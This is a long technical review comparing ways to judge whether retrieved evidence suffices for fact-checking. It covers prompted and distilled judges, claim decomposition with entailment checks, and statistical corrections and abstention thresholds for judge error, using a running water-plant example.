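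A fair comparison needs test labels that the teacher did not write. Otherwise, a student's score would show only how closely it copied its teacher. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), the researchers used the model Llama Guard 3 8B to label the training data for a smaller safety classifier, but not the test set. Wei and colleagues already had suitable labels from their annotators and could have used them to score ChatGPT and the students on the same 400 pairs.

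Direct prompting has done poorly on similar datasets, but the task was to decide whether stories were true, which requires more than deciding whether evidence is sufficient. In *FactGuard* (2025), prompted GPT-4o-mini reached an accuracy of 0.746 on Weibo21 and 0.845 on GossipCop, while BERT, trained on labelled stories, reached 0.754 and 0.862. BERT's score on Weibo21 is far below those in the EASE experiments, so *FactGuard*'s set-up was probably harder and the two papers' numbers are not comparable.

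The untrained judges may not be the best alternative to training either. A worked example helped Gemini in Joren and colleagues' experiment, and explicit steps helped the open models that Ye and colleagues tested. Wei and colleagues could have tried both methods on their open models before training them. A better prompt might have produced some of the gain that they attribute to training.

Their objection to ChatGPT is that it is closed. Training a model is one way to meet that objection, but a developer can now also prompt a large open model such as GPT-OSS 120B, which the TREC organisers used as a judge in 2025. Outsiders can download the model, keep the same version and repeat the test. Reproducibility is therefore a reason to choose open weights, but it justifies training a small model only if the large one is too expensive or less accurate.

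Even with trained judges, EASE isn't fully open, because for English stories it depends on GPT-4o to search for evidence, write the reasoning and analyse the tone. If OpenAI changes or withdraws that model, the judge will receive different material and may give different verdicts. Google's search results also change over time.

Wei, Han and colleagues (2025) promised in *EASE*, the project's code repository, to release all implementation details. By May 2026 they had released code for the search and the classifiers, but the repository's guide listed none of the material that matters most to the argument: the code for training the judges, the trained weights and ChatGPT's labels. Its format for the classifiers' data also has no field for a sufficiency label or its rationale. Anyone reproducing the judges would have to ask ChatGPT for new labels, and the current version might give different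 ones.

Speed is a weak reason for using a small judge in this system. When Wei and colleagues timed EASE on 400 stories, it took between 83 and 110 seconds per story. The search took 83 seconds of that, and each judge took about five. A smaller judge could still save money for a developer who checks many stories.

### Evidence against a story

The criteria call for detail that *supports* the story, so a judge can mark evidence as insufficient because it shows the story is false, as with the notice that the water plant is still closed. This flaw would not show up in the agreement figure or the final accuracy.

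Wei and colleagues describe a failure of EASE in which this may have happened. The story begins, "Climate change does not exacerbate the dangers posed by hurricanes", then cites the World Meteorological Organization on how global warming makes extreme weather worse. The correct label is "fake". EASE's search found several sources saying that climate change does make hurricanes more dangerous, and scientists who warned against blaming Hurricane Sandy on climate change alone.

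These findings are compatible, since climate change can make hurricanes more dangerous in general even if nobody can say how much it contributed to one storm. Wei and colleagues nevertheless call the evidence contradictory, and EASE set it aside. A judge that accepts evidence that either confirms or refutes a story could have accepted the sources, and EASE could then have labeled the story fake. EASE's judge might have treated the caveat about Sandy as a contradiction, or rejected the evidence because it did not support the story.

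The general-purpose model then concluded, much as the sources did, that climate change has no definite link to the number of hurricanes worldwide but has increased their strength, rainfall and associated risks. The second judge rejected this as inconsistent, although number and strength are different quantities. With only the story's tone left to judge, EASE classified it as real because it is calm and cites a respected organisation.

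At two stages, EASE had material that refuted the story but discarded it. Wei and colleagues partly blame the tone fallback, which can give the wrong answer when the writing is neutral, and suggest evaluating conflicting evidence in more detail. A separate label for refuting evidence would address the problem more directly, because the judge could then pass that evidence to the classifier.

The same kind of mistake can occur even when the final verdict is correct. Another story, also labelled fake, describes a terrifying power cut in Barcelona. EASE's search found a large power cut there in April 2025 but no sign of a recent one. The judge rejected this evidence as contradictory, although the two findings are consistent with each other and conflict only with the story. EASE still reached the right verdict because the tone classifier picked up the emotional language, so a test that counted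 only final verdicts would record this as a success.

These cases do not show how often the trained judges reject refuting evidence. EASE's high accuracy on fake stories in Weibo and Weibo21 suggests that this error rarely makes the final verdict wrong on those datasets, although the reasoning and tone classifiers may be compensating for it. Separate results for supporting and refuting evidence would show how common the error is. They matter because a student can fail to recognise an entire category. In *Decision Shifts, Lost Label Functionality, and an Inconclusive Grounding Audit* (2026), one student trained on the outputs of several teachers recognised none of the refuted claims in its test.

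Training makes a flaw in the instructions harder to correct. To change the standard in EASE, a developer would have to rewrite the prompt, collect new labels and train the judges again. The judges learn from ChatGPT's labels and may also copy its errors closely. In *CHSM8* (2026), a project on chess-playing models, 4.7% of a teacher's labels and 4.5% of its student's contradicted known facts about the games.

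### Labels that come before reasons

Wei and colleagues also hoped that training would produce faithful rationales, which give the judge's actual reasons for its label. None of their tests measures this, because the annotators compared labels and the final test counted correct verdicts. A judge could pass both while writing plausible reasons that did not affect its decision.

The output format gives some reason to doubt that ChatGPT's explanations show how it chose its labels. It had to write "sufficient" or "insufficient" before its reasons, and the students learned from those answers. Because a language model produces text in order, the written reasons cannot have influenced the label. They might still describe what did, but that would need to be tested. The sufficiency prompt of Joren and colleagues put the explanation first, so the explanation could affect the answer.

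Models can also learn to justify verdicts without training on justifications. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), a model trained to output only verdicts cited evidence in 93.4% of cases when given a new prompt to do so. Citing evidence on request is therefore weak proof that a model based its verdict on that evidence.

In EASE, the evidence classifier reads the rationale, so a misleading rationale could change the final verdict even when the sufficiency label is correct. The classifier cuts off its input after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words. Since the rationale follows the evidence, it would be cut first when the evidence is long.

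### A small classifier compared with prompted Claude models

A judge can be trained without another model's labels, and it doesn't have to be a language model. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* compares a small classifier with prompted language models as the judge in an agent called ProClaim. The agent searches for papers on a scientific claim, such as that one protein activates another. The judge scores the collected evidence from 0 to 1, and the agent is meant to stop searching when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

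The classifier is a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Its only input is ten numbers that summarise the papers, including their average similarity to the claim, the share that an entailment model labels contradictory, and their citation counts.

The researchers trained it on SciFact-Open, a collection of 279 scientific claims with labels for whether each paper supports or refutes the claim. They turned these into sufficiency labels with a simple rule. If *S* papers support a claim and *R* refute it, the size of the minority is

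*r* = min(*S*, *R*) / (*S* + *R*)

The evidence counts as insufficient when *r* is at least 0.5. Because *r* is the minority's share of the papers, it can never exceed 0.5, so among claims with evidence on record, only exact ties count as insufficient. Three supporting papers and two refuting ones give *r* = 0.4, which counts as sufficient. The label was meant to identify clear and unanimous evidence, which is a much stricter standard. The other insufficient examples were 73 claims with no evidence on record, which the researchers paired with one to three irrelevant papers. The classifier therefore had more opportunity to learn to detect irrelevant papers than to weigh conflicting ones.

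The researchers changed only the judge in ProClaim and ran each version on 40 claims from each of five scientific databases. They counted how often ProClaim's final verdict matched the one derived from the database. The first column of results combines the three databases on which the classifier scored highest, which cover protein signalling, cell receptors and exoplanets. The second column combines all five, adding gene regulation and nuclear physics.

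| Judge | Correct, three databases (120 claims) | Correct, all five (200 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 100 (83%) | 154 (77%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96 (80%) | 151 (75.5%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89 (74%) | 145 (72.5%) |
| Random scores | 83 (69%) | 139 (69.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84 (70%) | 136 (68%) |

On the three databases, the classifier's lead over Haiku was statistically significant (*p* = 0.022), but its lead over Sonnet was not (*p* = 0.50). This comparison also favours the classifier because it covers only the databases where the classifier did best. The classifier trailed Sonnet on gene regulation, 0.85 to 0.90, and Haiku on nuclear physics, 0.50 to 0.58. Across all five databases, it led Sonnet by only three claims in 200 and Haiku by nine.

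These results show that a tiny classifier can replace a much larger prompted model in this agent. They are a weaker test of how accurately either one judges evidence. Random scores led to slightly more correct verdicts than Qwen's, presumably because the agent can often reach the right verdict even when it stops at the wrong time. EASE's final accuracy is a limited measure of its judges for the same reason, as the Barcelona story shows.

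The prompted judges tended to be overconfident. On all 101 protein-signalling claims, most of Haiku's scores were close to 1, and the agent stopped after an average of 2.48 judgements. With the classifier as judge, the agent stopped after an average of 3.21, and its agreement with the database was 0.80, compared with 0.76 with Haiku. All judges had the same threshold of 0.8, so a higher threshold for Haiku might have narrowed the gap.

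A useful judge has to recognise which claims need more searching, since searching for longer does not explain the whole difference. When the researchers told the agent to use all four rounds regardless of the evidence, it searched longer on average than with the classifier but matched the databases on only 65% of the 200 claims.

ProClaim's prompt avoids the flaw in EASE's criteria by defining decisive evidence as equally sufficient whether it supports or refutes the claim. The prompted models could follow that standard without new training data. Their results also improved with capability, from 68% for Qwen to 75.5% for Sonnet, even though the researchers had turned off extended reasoning. A stronger prompted model could plausibly overtake the classifier, though the classifier would still be much cheaper to run.

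## The case for replacing one overall grade with small checks

Prompted and trained judges usually give one verdict on a whole body of evidence. Some researchers think this is the wrong task, because a single verdict combines several decisions and a reader can't tell which one went wrong. They would break the text into separate statements, find the passage that bears on each one, and check only whether the statement follows from that passage. A fixed rule would then combine the results.

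Each check is a narrow reading task that a small, cheap model may be able to do. A failed check also shows which statement is at fault, so a person can review one sentence and one passage instead of rereading everything.

### A two-sentence answer, checked step by step

Suppose a system retrieves an official notice about the water plant and an article on the plant's history, then answers a user's question with "The water plant reopened on Monday after engineers replaced a cracked pump. It supplies 40,000 homes."

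The answer splits into three statements. In the last one, "it" becomes "the water plant" so the statement makes sense on its own. The checker then pairs each statement with the nearest passage and decides whether it follows from that passage.

| Statement | Nearest passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The water plant reopened on Monday | Notice: "The plant reopened on Monday" | Supported |
| Engineers replaced a cracked pump before the water plant reopened | Notice: "Engineers replaced a cracked pump before the reopening" | Supported |
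| The water plant supplies 40,000 homes | Article: "The plant supplies 14,000 homes" | Refuted |

The meaning of the final score depends on the rule for combining the checks. If the score is the share of supported statements, the answer scores 2/3. A stricter rule would reject the whole answer because one statement failed. A rule for sufficiency should count refuted statements as well as supported ones, so the evidence scores 3/3 even though the answer contains an error. Without the history article, the sufficiency score would fall to 2/3 and the support score would not change.

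Under the strict rule, a checker's errors also accumulate across statements. If it accepts 95% of supported statements and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a fully supported answer of ten statements only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

### Splitting text without losing its context

The method grew out of earlier work on factual consistency, meaning whether a text agrees with its source. In 2022, Honovich and colleagues combined eleven datasets into a benchmark called TRUE. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes TRUE as the direct predecessor of LLM-AggreFact and of the paper's own entailment method. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks a long text into "atomic" facts and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. The same year, Zha and colleagues introduced AlignScore, which compares a text with its source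 using a single general scoring function.

When a model splits text into separate statements, they can lose the context needed to check them. For example, nobody can check "It supplies 40,000 homes" without knowing what "it" is. Current methods try to prevent this. The prompt in *TriQua* (2026) includes the question and the surrounding context, with an instruction to split only the target text. *DecMetrics* (2025) rewrites statements after splitting to restore missing context, and filters out unverifiable material, such as hypothetical examples.

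Hand checks suggest that serious splitting errors are rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 statements from 15 responses. Only one misstated the original response, and another 13 (3.2%) were accurate but unclear without the surrounding text.

*VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, found splitting problems in 11 of 120 text segments, including five where splitting had slightly changed the meaning. After the researchers corrected the faulty splits and reran the checks, scores changed by an average of 0.07 for the affected segments, but by only 0.006 across all 120. Splitting errors therefore matter little when a developer averages many scores, but they could change the verdict on a single answer, especially under the strict rule.

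Splitting too little is also a risk. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which the verifier accepts an unsplit statement on evidence for only some of its parts. In the water-plant answer, a checker that treated the first sentence as one statement might accept it because the notice confirms the reopening, without checking the claim about the pump.

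Splitting one overall grade into small checks may add little when the judge is a capable language model. When Ye and colleagues tested splitting without their four reading steps, it improved results on LLM-AggreFact by only about one percentage point.

### An entailment graph compared with a language model

Kumar and colleagues tested whether small checks need a language model. Their checker uses DeBERTa, a small entailment model, to compare an answer's statements with the sentences of its source. It stores the results in a graph whose links represent relations such as support and conflict. It then reports an error, along with the evidence for it, wherever the graph contains certain fixed patterns.

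A test compared the graph with a prompted judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 390 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the errors in answers based on retrieved passages. Recall is the share of marked errors that a checker finds, and a false alarm is when a checker flags an answer that has no marked errors.

| Checker | Recall | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 0.927 | 5.6 |
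| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.915 | 7.5 |

The graph found about as many errors as Gemini and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did better on answers written from structured data, while Gemini did better on question answering. Part of the graph's lead may come from how Kumar and colleagues ran Gemini. They sampled it three times per answer and kept everything it flagged as an error in any run, which increases both recall and false alarms.

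Both checkers still raise too many false alarms to approve or reject whole answers under the strict rule. They average more than five per error-free answer, so a system that rejected every answer with a complaint would probably reject most of the error-free ones.

The graph's result depended heavily on how it combined the checks. When Kumar and colleagues used the same entailment model to compare one pair of texts at a time, recall was only 0.64. The model gave statements with marked errors a median entailment score of 0.986, almost as high as the 0.995 for error-free statements. With this model, comparing each statement with a passage would not have been enough.

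The graph failed on summaries, which often paraphrase their source. On 200 pairs of correct and incorrect summaries, it flagged 96% of the incorrect ones but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522, close to chance. Summaries were also hard for Gemini, which scored 0.700 on a larger sample. Kumar and colleagues attribute the graph's failure to its entailment model, which treated paraphrases as unsupported. For example, it might reject "the water plant is back in service" when the source says the plant reopened.

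Training a small model for the task can help it handle paraphrase better. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the graph had a balanced accuracy of 0.621. The published score for MiniCheck-FT5, a smaller relative of MiniCheck-7B, is 0.750, but that score covers the full test set.

### Requiring a citation for each complaint

A developer can also keep the language model but require it to cite a passage for each judgement. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 166 RAGTruth answers. They numbered the source sentences and told Gemini to cite one for every error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while recall fell only from 0.927 to 0.922.

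This is an easy change to make to a prompt, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 33 of the answers were error-free, so the difference is about 16 false alarms, from one run with one judge. Kumar and colleagues had set a target of a 25% reduction before the test, but the actual reduction was 14%.

The same answers provide some support for finding the relevant passages before checking. With only the three source sentences nearest each statement, or 11% of the source, Gemini's recall was 0.908, close to its 0.927 with the full source, but false alarms rose to 3.73 per error-free answer. Giving Gemini the entailment graph as text worked much worse, with 18.4 false alarms. The graph was useful with fixed rules for reading it, but Gemini did not apply similar rules by itself.

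### Ev2R

Small checks can also score the evidence that a fact-checking system retrieves. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2026), in *Ev2R*, compare it with reference evidence that people collected for the same claim. A language model splits both into atomic facts and checks each fact against the other set. Precision is the share of retrieved facts that the reference evidence supports, and recall is the share of reference facts that the retrieved evidence supports. The two combine into a single number, F₁:

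F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other half of the score comes from a DeBERTa model trained to predict verdicts from a claim and its evidence. If *p* is the probability it gives to the correct verdict, then

Ev2R = 0.5 × F₁ + 0.5 × *p*

Suppose the reference evidence supports three of five retrieved facts, and the retrieved evidence supports three of four reference facts. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F₁ is about 0.67. If *p* is 0.9, the final score is about 0.78.

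The study uses a verdict model because different evidence can justify the same verdict. One claim is that Nigeria is the fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by people living abroad. The reference evidence ranks Nigeria seventh, and the retrieved evidence ranks it sixth. Both refute the claim, but they count as a mismatch when their facts are compared.

To test Ev2R, Akhtar and colleagues compared its scores with 278 human ratings of evidence from systems that had competed on the AVeriTeC dataset. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. When GPT-4o did the small checks, the correlation was 0.50 with ratings of whether the retrieved and reference evidence led to the same verdict, and 0.32 with ratings of coverage, or how much of the reference evidence the retrieved evidence contained.

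Most of the agreement on verdicts seems to come from the verdict model, which had a correlation of 0.49 on its own, compared with 0.30 for the atomic facts alone. On coverage, its correlation of 0.34 was about as high as the full method's. These results give little reason to prefer small checks to an overall judgement by a trained model, although small checks did much better than the competition's earlier word-matching score, which had a correlation close to 0 on both measures.

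Small checks have a clearer advantage when irrelevant features of the evidence change. Adding redundant sentences lowered atomic-fact recall by 0.1%, but METEOR, a common word-matching measure, by 26%. Removing a substantial part of the evidence lowered recall by about 60%, as it should.

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes the next AVeriTeC competition, which adopted the atomic-fact part of Ev2R. A correct verdict earned credit only if recall was above 0.5. The organisers ignored precision so that systems would not lose credit for adding useful background. On 198 human ratings, recall had a correlation of 0.40 with coverage and 0.24 with relevance.

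Some of the errors were serious. One piece of evidence scored highly because its wording resembled the reference, although its numbers contradicted those in the reference. Another received top marks from a human rater but scored poorly because it was worded differently from the reference and had a very different length.

The choice of score may also have affected the ranking. The winning team had come third in the first competition with much the same system. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), the team attributes its rise partly to the new score and notes that systems could inflate the old score by submitting duplicate evidence.

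Ev2R can't judge evidence for a new claim, because it needs reference evidence and a known verdict. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos also tested a version that needs neither. It splits the claim into facts and counts those that the retrieved evidence supports or refutes, much like the sufficiency rule in the water-plant example. With GPT-4o, its scores had a correlation of 0.24 with the human ratings of verdict agreement. This version was at a disadvantage because the human raters compared the retrieved evidence with reference evidence that it wasn't given.

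### Evidence spread over several documents

Another objection is that the evidence for one statement may be spread across several documents. Suppose one document says that repairs to the water plant ended on Sunday, and another says that the plant reopened the day after the repairs. Together they show that the plant reopened on Monday, but neither shows this alone. Splitting that claim further would not help, because it is already a single fact.

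The usual reply is to pool the documents before checking. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this for questions that need several rounds of searching. A language model labels each statement using evidence from every round. The system uses these labels to set a threshold, then filters the statements in new answers by a cheaper relevance score:

*R*(*c*) = max over documents *d* of [sim(*x*, *d*) × sim(*c*, *d*)]₊

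Here *c* is the statement, *x* is the question, and sim measures how similar two texts are. The symbol [ ]₊ replaces negative values with 0. A document with a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.9 to the statement scores 0.72.

Pooling solves only part of the problem. The language model can combine the two documents about the repairs, but the relevance score uses only the best document. A document can also be similar to a statement without supporting it, so the closure notice could score highly for the statement that the plant reopened.

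In *HALU-J*, Wang, Chern and colleagues (2024) propose a compromise that keeps an overall verdict. They object that most claim-checking systems treat all the retrieved evidence alike. Their trained judge sorts the passages by relevance, analyses them one by one, and combines its findings. On 1,238 claims with seven to nine passages each, its accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. However, GPT models had written most of the passages in both its training and test data, so the test may have favoured the trained judge. On HaluEval, an outside benchmark, GPT-4o scored higher, at 0.81 to the judge's 0.65.

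### Support from unreliable sources

None of these methods shows that a source is trustworthy, so the forged notice on the water company's letterhead would pass them too. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024) noted in the first version of *Ev2R* that labels such as "supports" describe how a claim relates to its evidence and do not imply that the claim is correct. This limit matters in practice in the second AVeriTeC competition, where Reddit and the US National Library of Medicine were both among the most common sources of documents.

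Supporters of small checks can reply that the method makes source quality easier to examine. Each result is tied to a passage, so a developer can add a separate check on where the passage came from and exclude support from anonymous posts.

Checking each passage only against the statement would not detect repeated evidence, because a rule that counts supporting passages would count two copies of one neighbour's message as separate support. Contradictions cause a similar problem, since a rule that requires only one supporting passage would accept the statement even if another passage contradicted it. To catch these cases, the system also has to compare the passages with each other.

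## The case for measuring and correcting a judge's errors

Prompted judges, trained judges and small checks all make mistakes. Some researchers argue that these mistakes matter less if a developer knows how often the judge errs. People label a random sample of the judge's items, and the developer uses their labels to estimate the error rates and correct the totals. For individual items, the system can withhold the verdicts that are most likely to be wrong.

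### Correcting a total

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a search system finds sufficient evidence. The judge's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of sufficient items that it labels "sufficient". Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of insufficient items that it labels "insufficient". If *θ* is the true share of sufficient items, the judge will label this share "sufficient":

*p* = *Se* × *θ* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *θ*)

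The first term counts correct "sufficient" labels and the second counts mistaken ones. Solving for *θ* gives the correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*θ* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and labels 66% of 1,000 items "sufficient". The corrected share is (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 60%. This matches the judge's labels, because it would accept 540 of the 600 sufficient items and 120 of the 400 insufficient ones, for a total of 660.

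The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the random error in *p*. The variance grows by a factor of 1/0.6², or about 2.8. With 1,000 items, the 95% margin of error rises from 2.9 percentage points to 4.9.

That margin is correct only if the two error rates are known exactly. If the developer estimated them from another 200 items, 120 sufficient and 80 insufficient, the margin grows to about 9.9 points. Those 200 human labels alone would have given a margin of 6.8 points, so here the developer would do better to ignore the judge than to use it this way. Many evaluations leave out this source of error. *LLMs Judging LLMs*, by Vossler, Xia and colleagues, points out that using a judge without reference labels accounts for the randomness of the sample but not for uncertainty about the judge's quality.

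A corrected total also doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, such as which 120 of the 660 "sufficient" labels in the example are mistaken.

### When the error rates change

The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the labelled sample as on the remaining items. Suppose the sample contains mostly official notices, while the remaining items are mostly anonymous posts, on which the judge's specificity is only 0.5. If 60% of those items are sufficient, the judge will label 74% "sufficient", and the formula will reduce this only to 73%. Judging more posts would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

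Drawing the sample at random from the items to be judged prevents this, but the rates may change again when the developer moves to a new subject. They can also differ between the systems being evaluated. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) therefore argue in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a developer must estimate the judge's bias separately for each system.

A change in the share of sufficient items does less harm. If the share rises to 80% and the error rates stay the same, the judge will label 78% of items "sufficient" and the formula will correctly return 80%.

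### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the human labels. It measures the judge's net error on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's total:

estimate = judge's share on unlabelled items + (human share − judge's share on labelled items)

If the judge labels 66% of both sets "sufficient" and people label 60% of the sample "sufficient", the estimate is 66% + (60% − 66%) = 60%. A refined version takes a weighted average of this estimate and the share that people labeled "sufficient". The best weight for the estimate depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and it is 0 if the judge's labels provide no useful information.

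Here is how the methods compare in the running example, with 200 human labels and 1,000 further items that only the judge has labelled:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±9.9 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.53) | ±5.6 points |

Prediction-powered inference depends more on random sampling, because the judge's net error changes with the mix of items. The judge in the example overstates the share of sufficient items by 6 points when the true share is 60%, but understates it by 2 points when the true share is 80%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. An adjustment measured on the 60% collection would make the estimate for the 80% collection worse.

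### Putting bounds on the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) again uses the two error rates but restricts them to set bounds. Within those bounds, the method finds the combination of true share, sensitivity and specificity that makes all the observed labels most probable. When human labels are scarce, the bounds stop the estimate from drifting towards implausible values.

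Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from the human labels, so the method still needs those labels, although the bounds could instead come from outside knowledge of the judge. They use 75% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 75% probability given the data and a neutral starting assumption. If the judge recognised 108 of 120 sufficient items, the method would restrict its sensitivity to between about 0.86 and 0.92.

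They tested the method on a classifier's errors in detecting toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe responses. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of prediction-powered inference and similar methods, roughly the gain from labelling 10% more items by hand. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

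Bounds that exclude the true rates can make the estimate worse. Shen and colleagues proved that if a developer fixes the rates at slightly wrong values, adding more data does not remove the resulting bias. They did not prove a corresponding result for bounds calculated from the same labels as the estimate, so the evidence there comes from experiments.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve. It applies when the share of outputs the judge grades correctly, pass or fail, is at least half but no more than the evaluated model's true score, which is the share of its outputs that deserve a pass. In that case, the judge's grades can at most double the value of the human labels. With 500 human labels, the developer can do no better than someone with 1,000 human labels and no judge, however many outputs the judge grades.

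The result covers unbiased methods that use a random sample of human labels and do not model how the judge's errors depend on each item's content. Their gain is at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, *ρ*² is at most 0.5.

A judge that often agrees with people may still not save any human labels. Suppose 90% of a system's citations support its statements, and a judge passes 90% of citations at random. The judge will be right 82% of the time, and the share it passes will be correct on average, but its grades will save no human labels because they contain no information about which citations are good.

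The limit applies to new models that may be better than the judge. A judge that grades against its own answers will mark a better model's correct answers wrong wherever the judge's answers are wrong. For yes-or-no questions, Dorner and colleagues showed that such a judge can completely reverse a ranking. This happens if every evaluated model gets right everything the judge gets right, because the judge then marks each additional correct answer wrong.

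In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, a judge's pass-or-fail grades doubled the value of human labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In other cases, the gain was often far smaller.

The limit is looser when judging is easier than the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the maximum gain from prediction-powered inference rises from twofold to fourfold. Checking evidence could often be easier than the task. For example, checking whether an official notice says that a water plant reopened may well be easier than finding the notice and writing an accurate answer.

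A developer can also combine several inexpensive signals. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses signals such as judge scores, the model's own confidence and comparisons with other models to estimate accuracy separately for groups of questions, such as difficulty levels. It reports efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times. Its formula for the gain is 1/(1 − (1 − *π*)*R*²), where *π* is the share of items with human labels and *R*² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain within a group. A gain of 2.73 would require an *R*² of at least 0.63, which is a high standard for a judge of uncertain quality.

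### Withholding uncertain verdicts

A corrected total is little help to a reader who wants to know whether one claim has enough evidence. For that, a system can accept the judge's verdict when its reported confidence is above a threshold and abstain otherwise. The developer has to set the threshold using labelled data, because a judge that reports 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time.

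Suppose the developer wants no more than 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. At one threshold, the system accepts 200 verdicts on labelled items, and 12 of them (6%) are wrong. That rate may be low by luck, so the developer calculates a 95% upper bound on the true rate. The bound is about 9.5%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, the observed rate would be only 7.5%, but the bound would be about 11.3% and the threshold would fail.

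In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this idea to judges that choose the better of two texts. They started with the strictest threshold and lowered it until the upper bound reached the chosen limit. Their system uses a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is too low. It abstains only when the strongest model's confidence is also too low.

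When GPT-4 judged every pair in a collection of chatbot conversations, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The escalating system judged 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on over 80% of those. Cheaper models made 88.1% of its judgements. It needed about 500 human labels to set the thresholds.

The safety margin in the upper bound was important. Jung and colleagues tested GPT-4 on summaries with a target of 90% agreement. A threshold set from the observed error rate alone met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. The full method met it in 90.8% of splits, close to the 90% it was designed for, and judged almost as many summaries as the simpler method.

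The number of items a system can judge depends on how it measures confidence. Jung and colleagues simulated different annotators by prompting each model several times with examples of different people's preferences, then averaged the results. Confidence fell when the simulated annotators disagreed. On one dataset, this method reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.22 to 0.10.

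Judges that give graded scores can report a range instead of abstaining. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares nine ways to build intervals that should contain the human score at a chosen rate.

### Searching before abstaining

A judge that abstains whenever it is unsure leaves some cases undecided that it could settle with more information. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system that searches the web before abstaining. The judge first decides, without searching, whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its confidence is too low, it reads the top three search results and decides again. If its confidence is still too low, the system abstains. Each stage has its own confidence threshold, and the developer chooses both thresholds together using labelled data.

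The table shows the share of answers on which the system gave a verdict when the model Qwen3-8B both wrote and judged them. The percentages in the headings are the highest error rates permitted among accepted verdicts.

| Questions | No search, 20% | With search, 20% | With search, 20%, strict | With search, 10% | With search, 10%, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% | 63% | 1% |
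| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

The "strict" columns matter because the guarantee holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues tried many pairs and kept the one that accepted the most answers, so the chosen pair is more likely to have passed by luck. The strict version accounts for every pair tried, and at a 10% limit it accepts almost no answers. Badshah and colleagues consider it far too cautious, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. In their tests, the ordinary version's average error rate over 100 random splits stayed within the limit. A developer who needs a formal guarantee would still need to use the strict version or choose from a much smaller set of thresholds.

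Much of the apparent gain from searching may come from a change in the judge's confidence scores and not from new evidence. At the 20% limit, 5% of HotpotQA answers received a verdict without the second prompt, and 74% did with the second prompt and real search results. When Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the second prompt with no search results in it, 57% of answers still received a verdict.

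With the same thresholds, the error rates stayed within their limits three months later, even though on average fewer than half of the top search results were the same. A developer would still need to set new thresholds after changing the judge, the task or the model that writes the answers.

A judge's confidence is unreliable when the evidence conflicts. If two anonymous posts disagree about the water plant, a judge may confidently accept one and ignore the other. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes this problem and proposes a separate check on whether the evidence permits a definite verdict. Dorner and colleagues note that a judge can also distort comparisons between systems by abstaining more often on one system's good answers than on another's.

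### Errors in the human labels

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but this assumption can fail badly on difficult items. At TREC, a third reader who reviewed disagreements between GPT-4o and the original assessors sided with GPT-4o more often.

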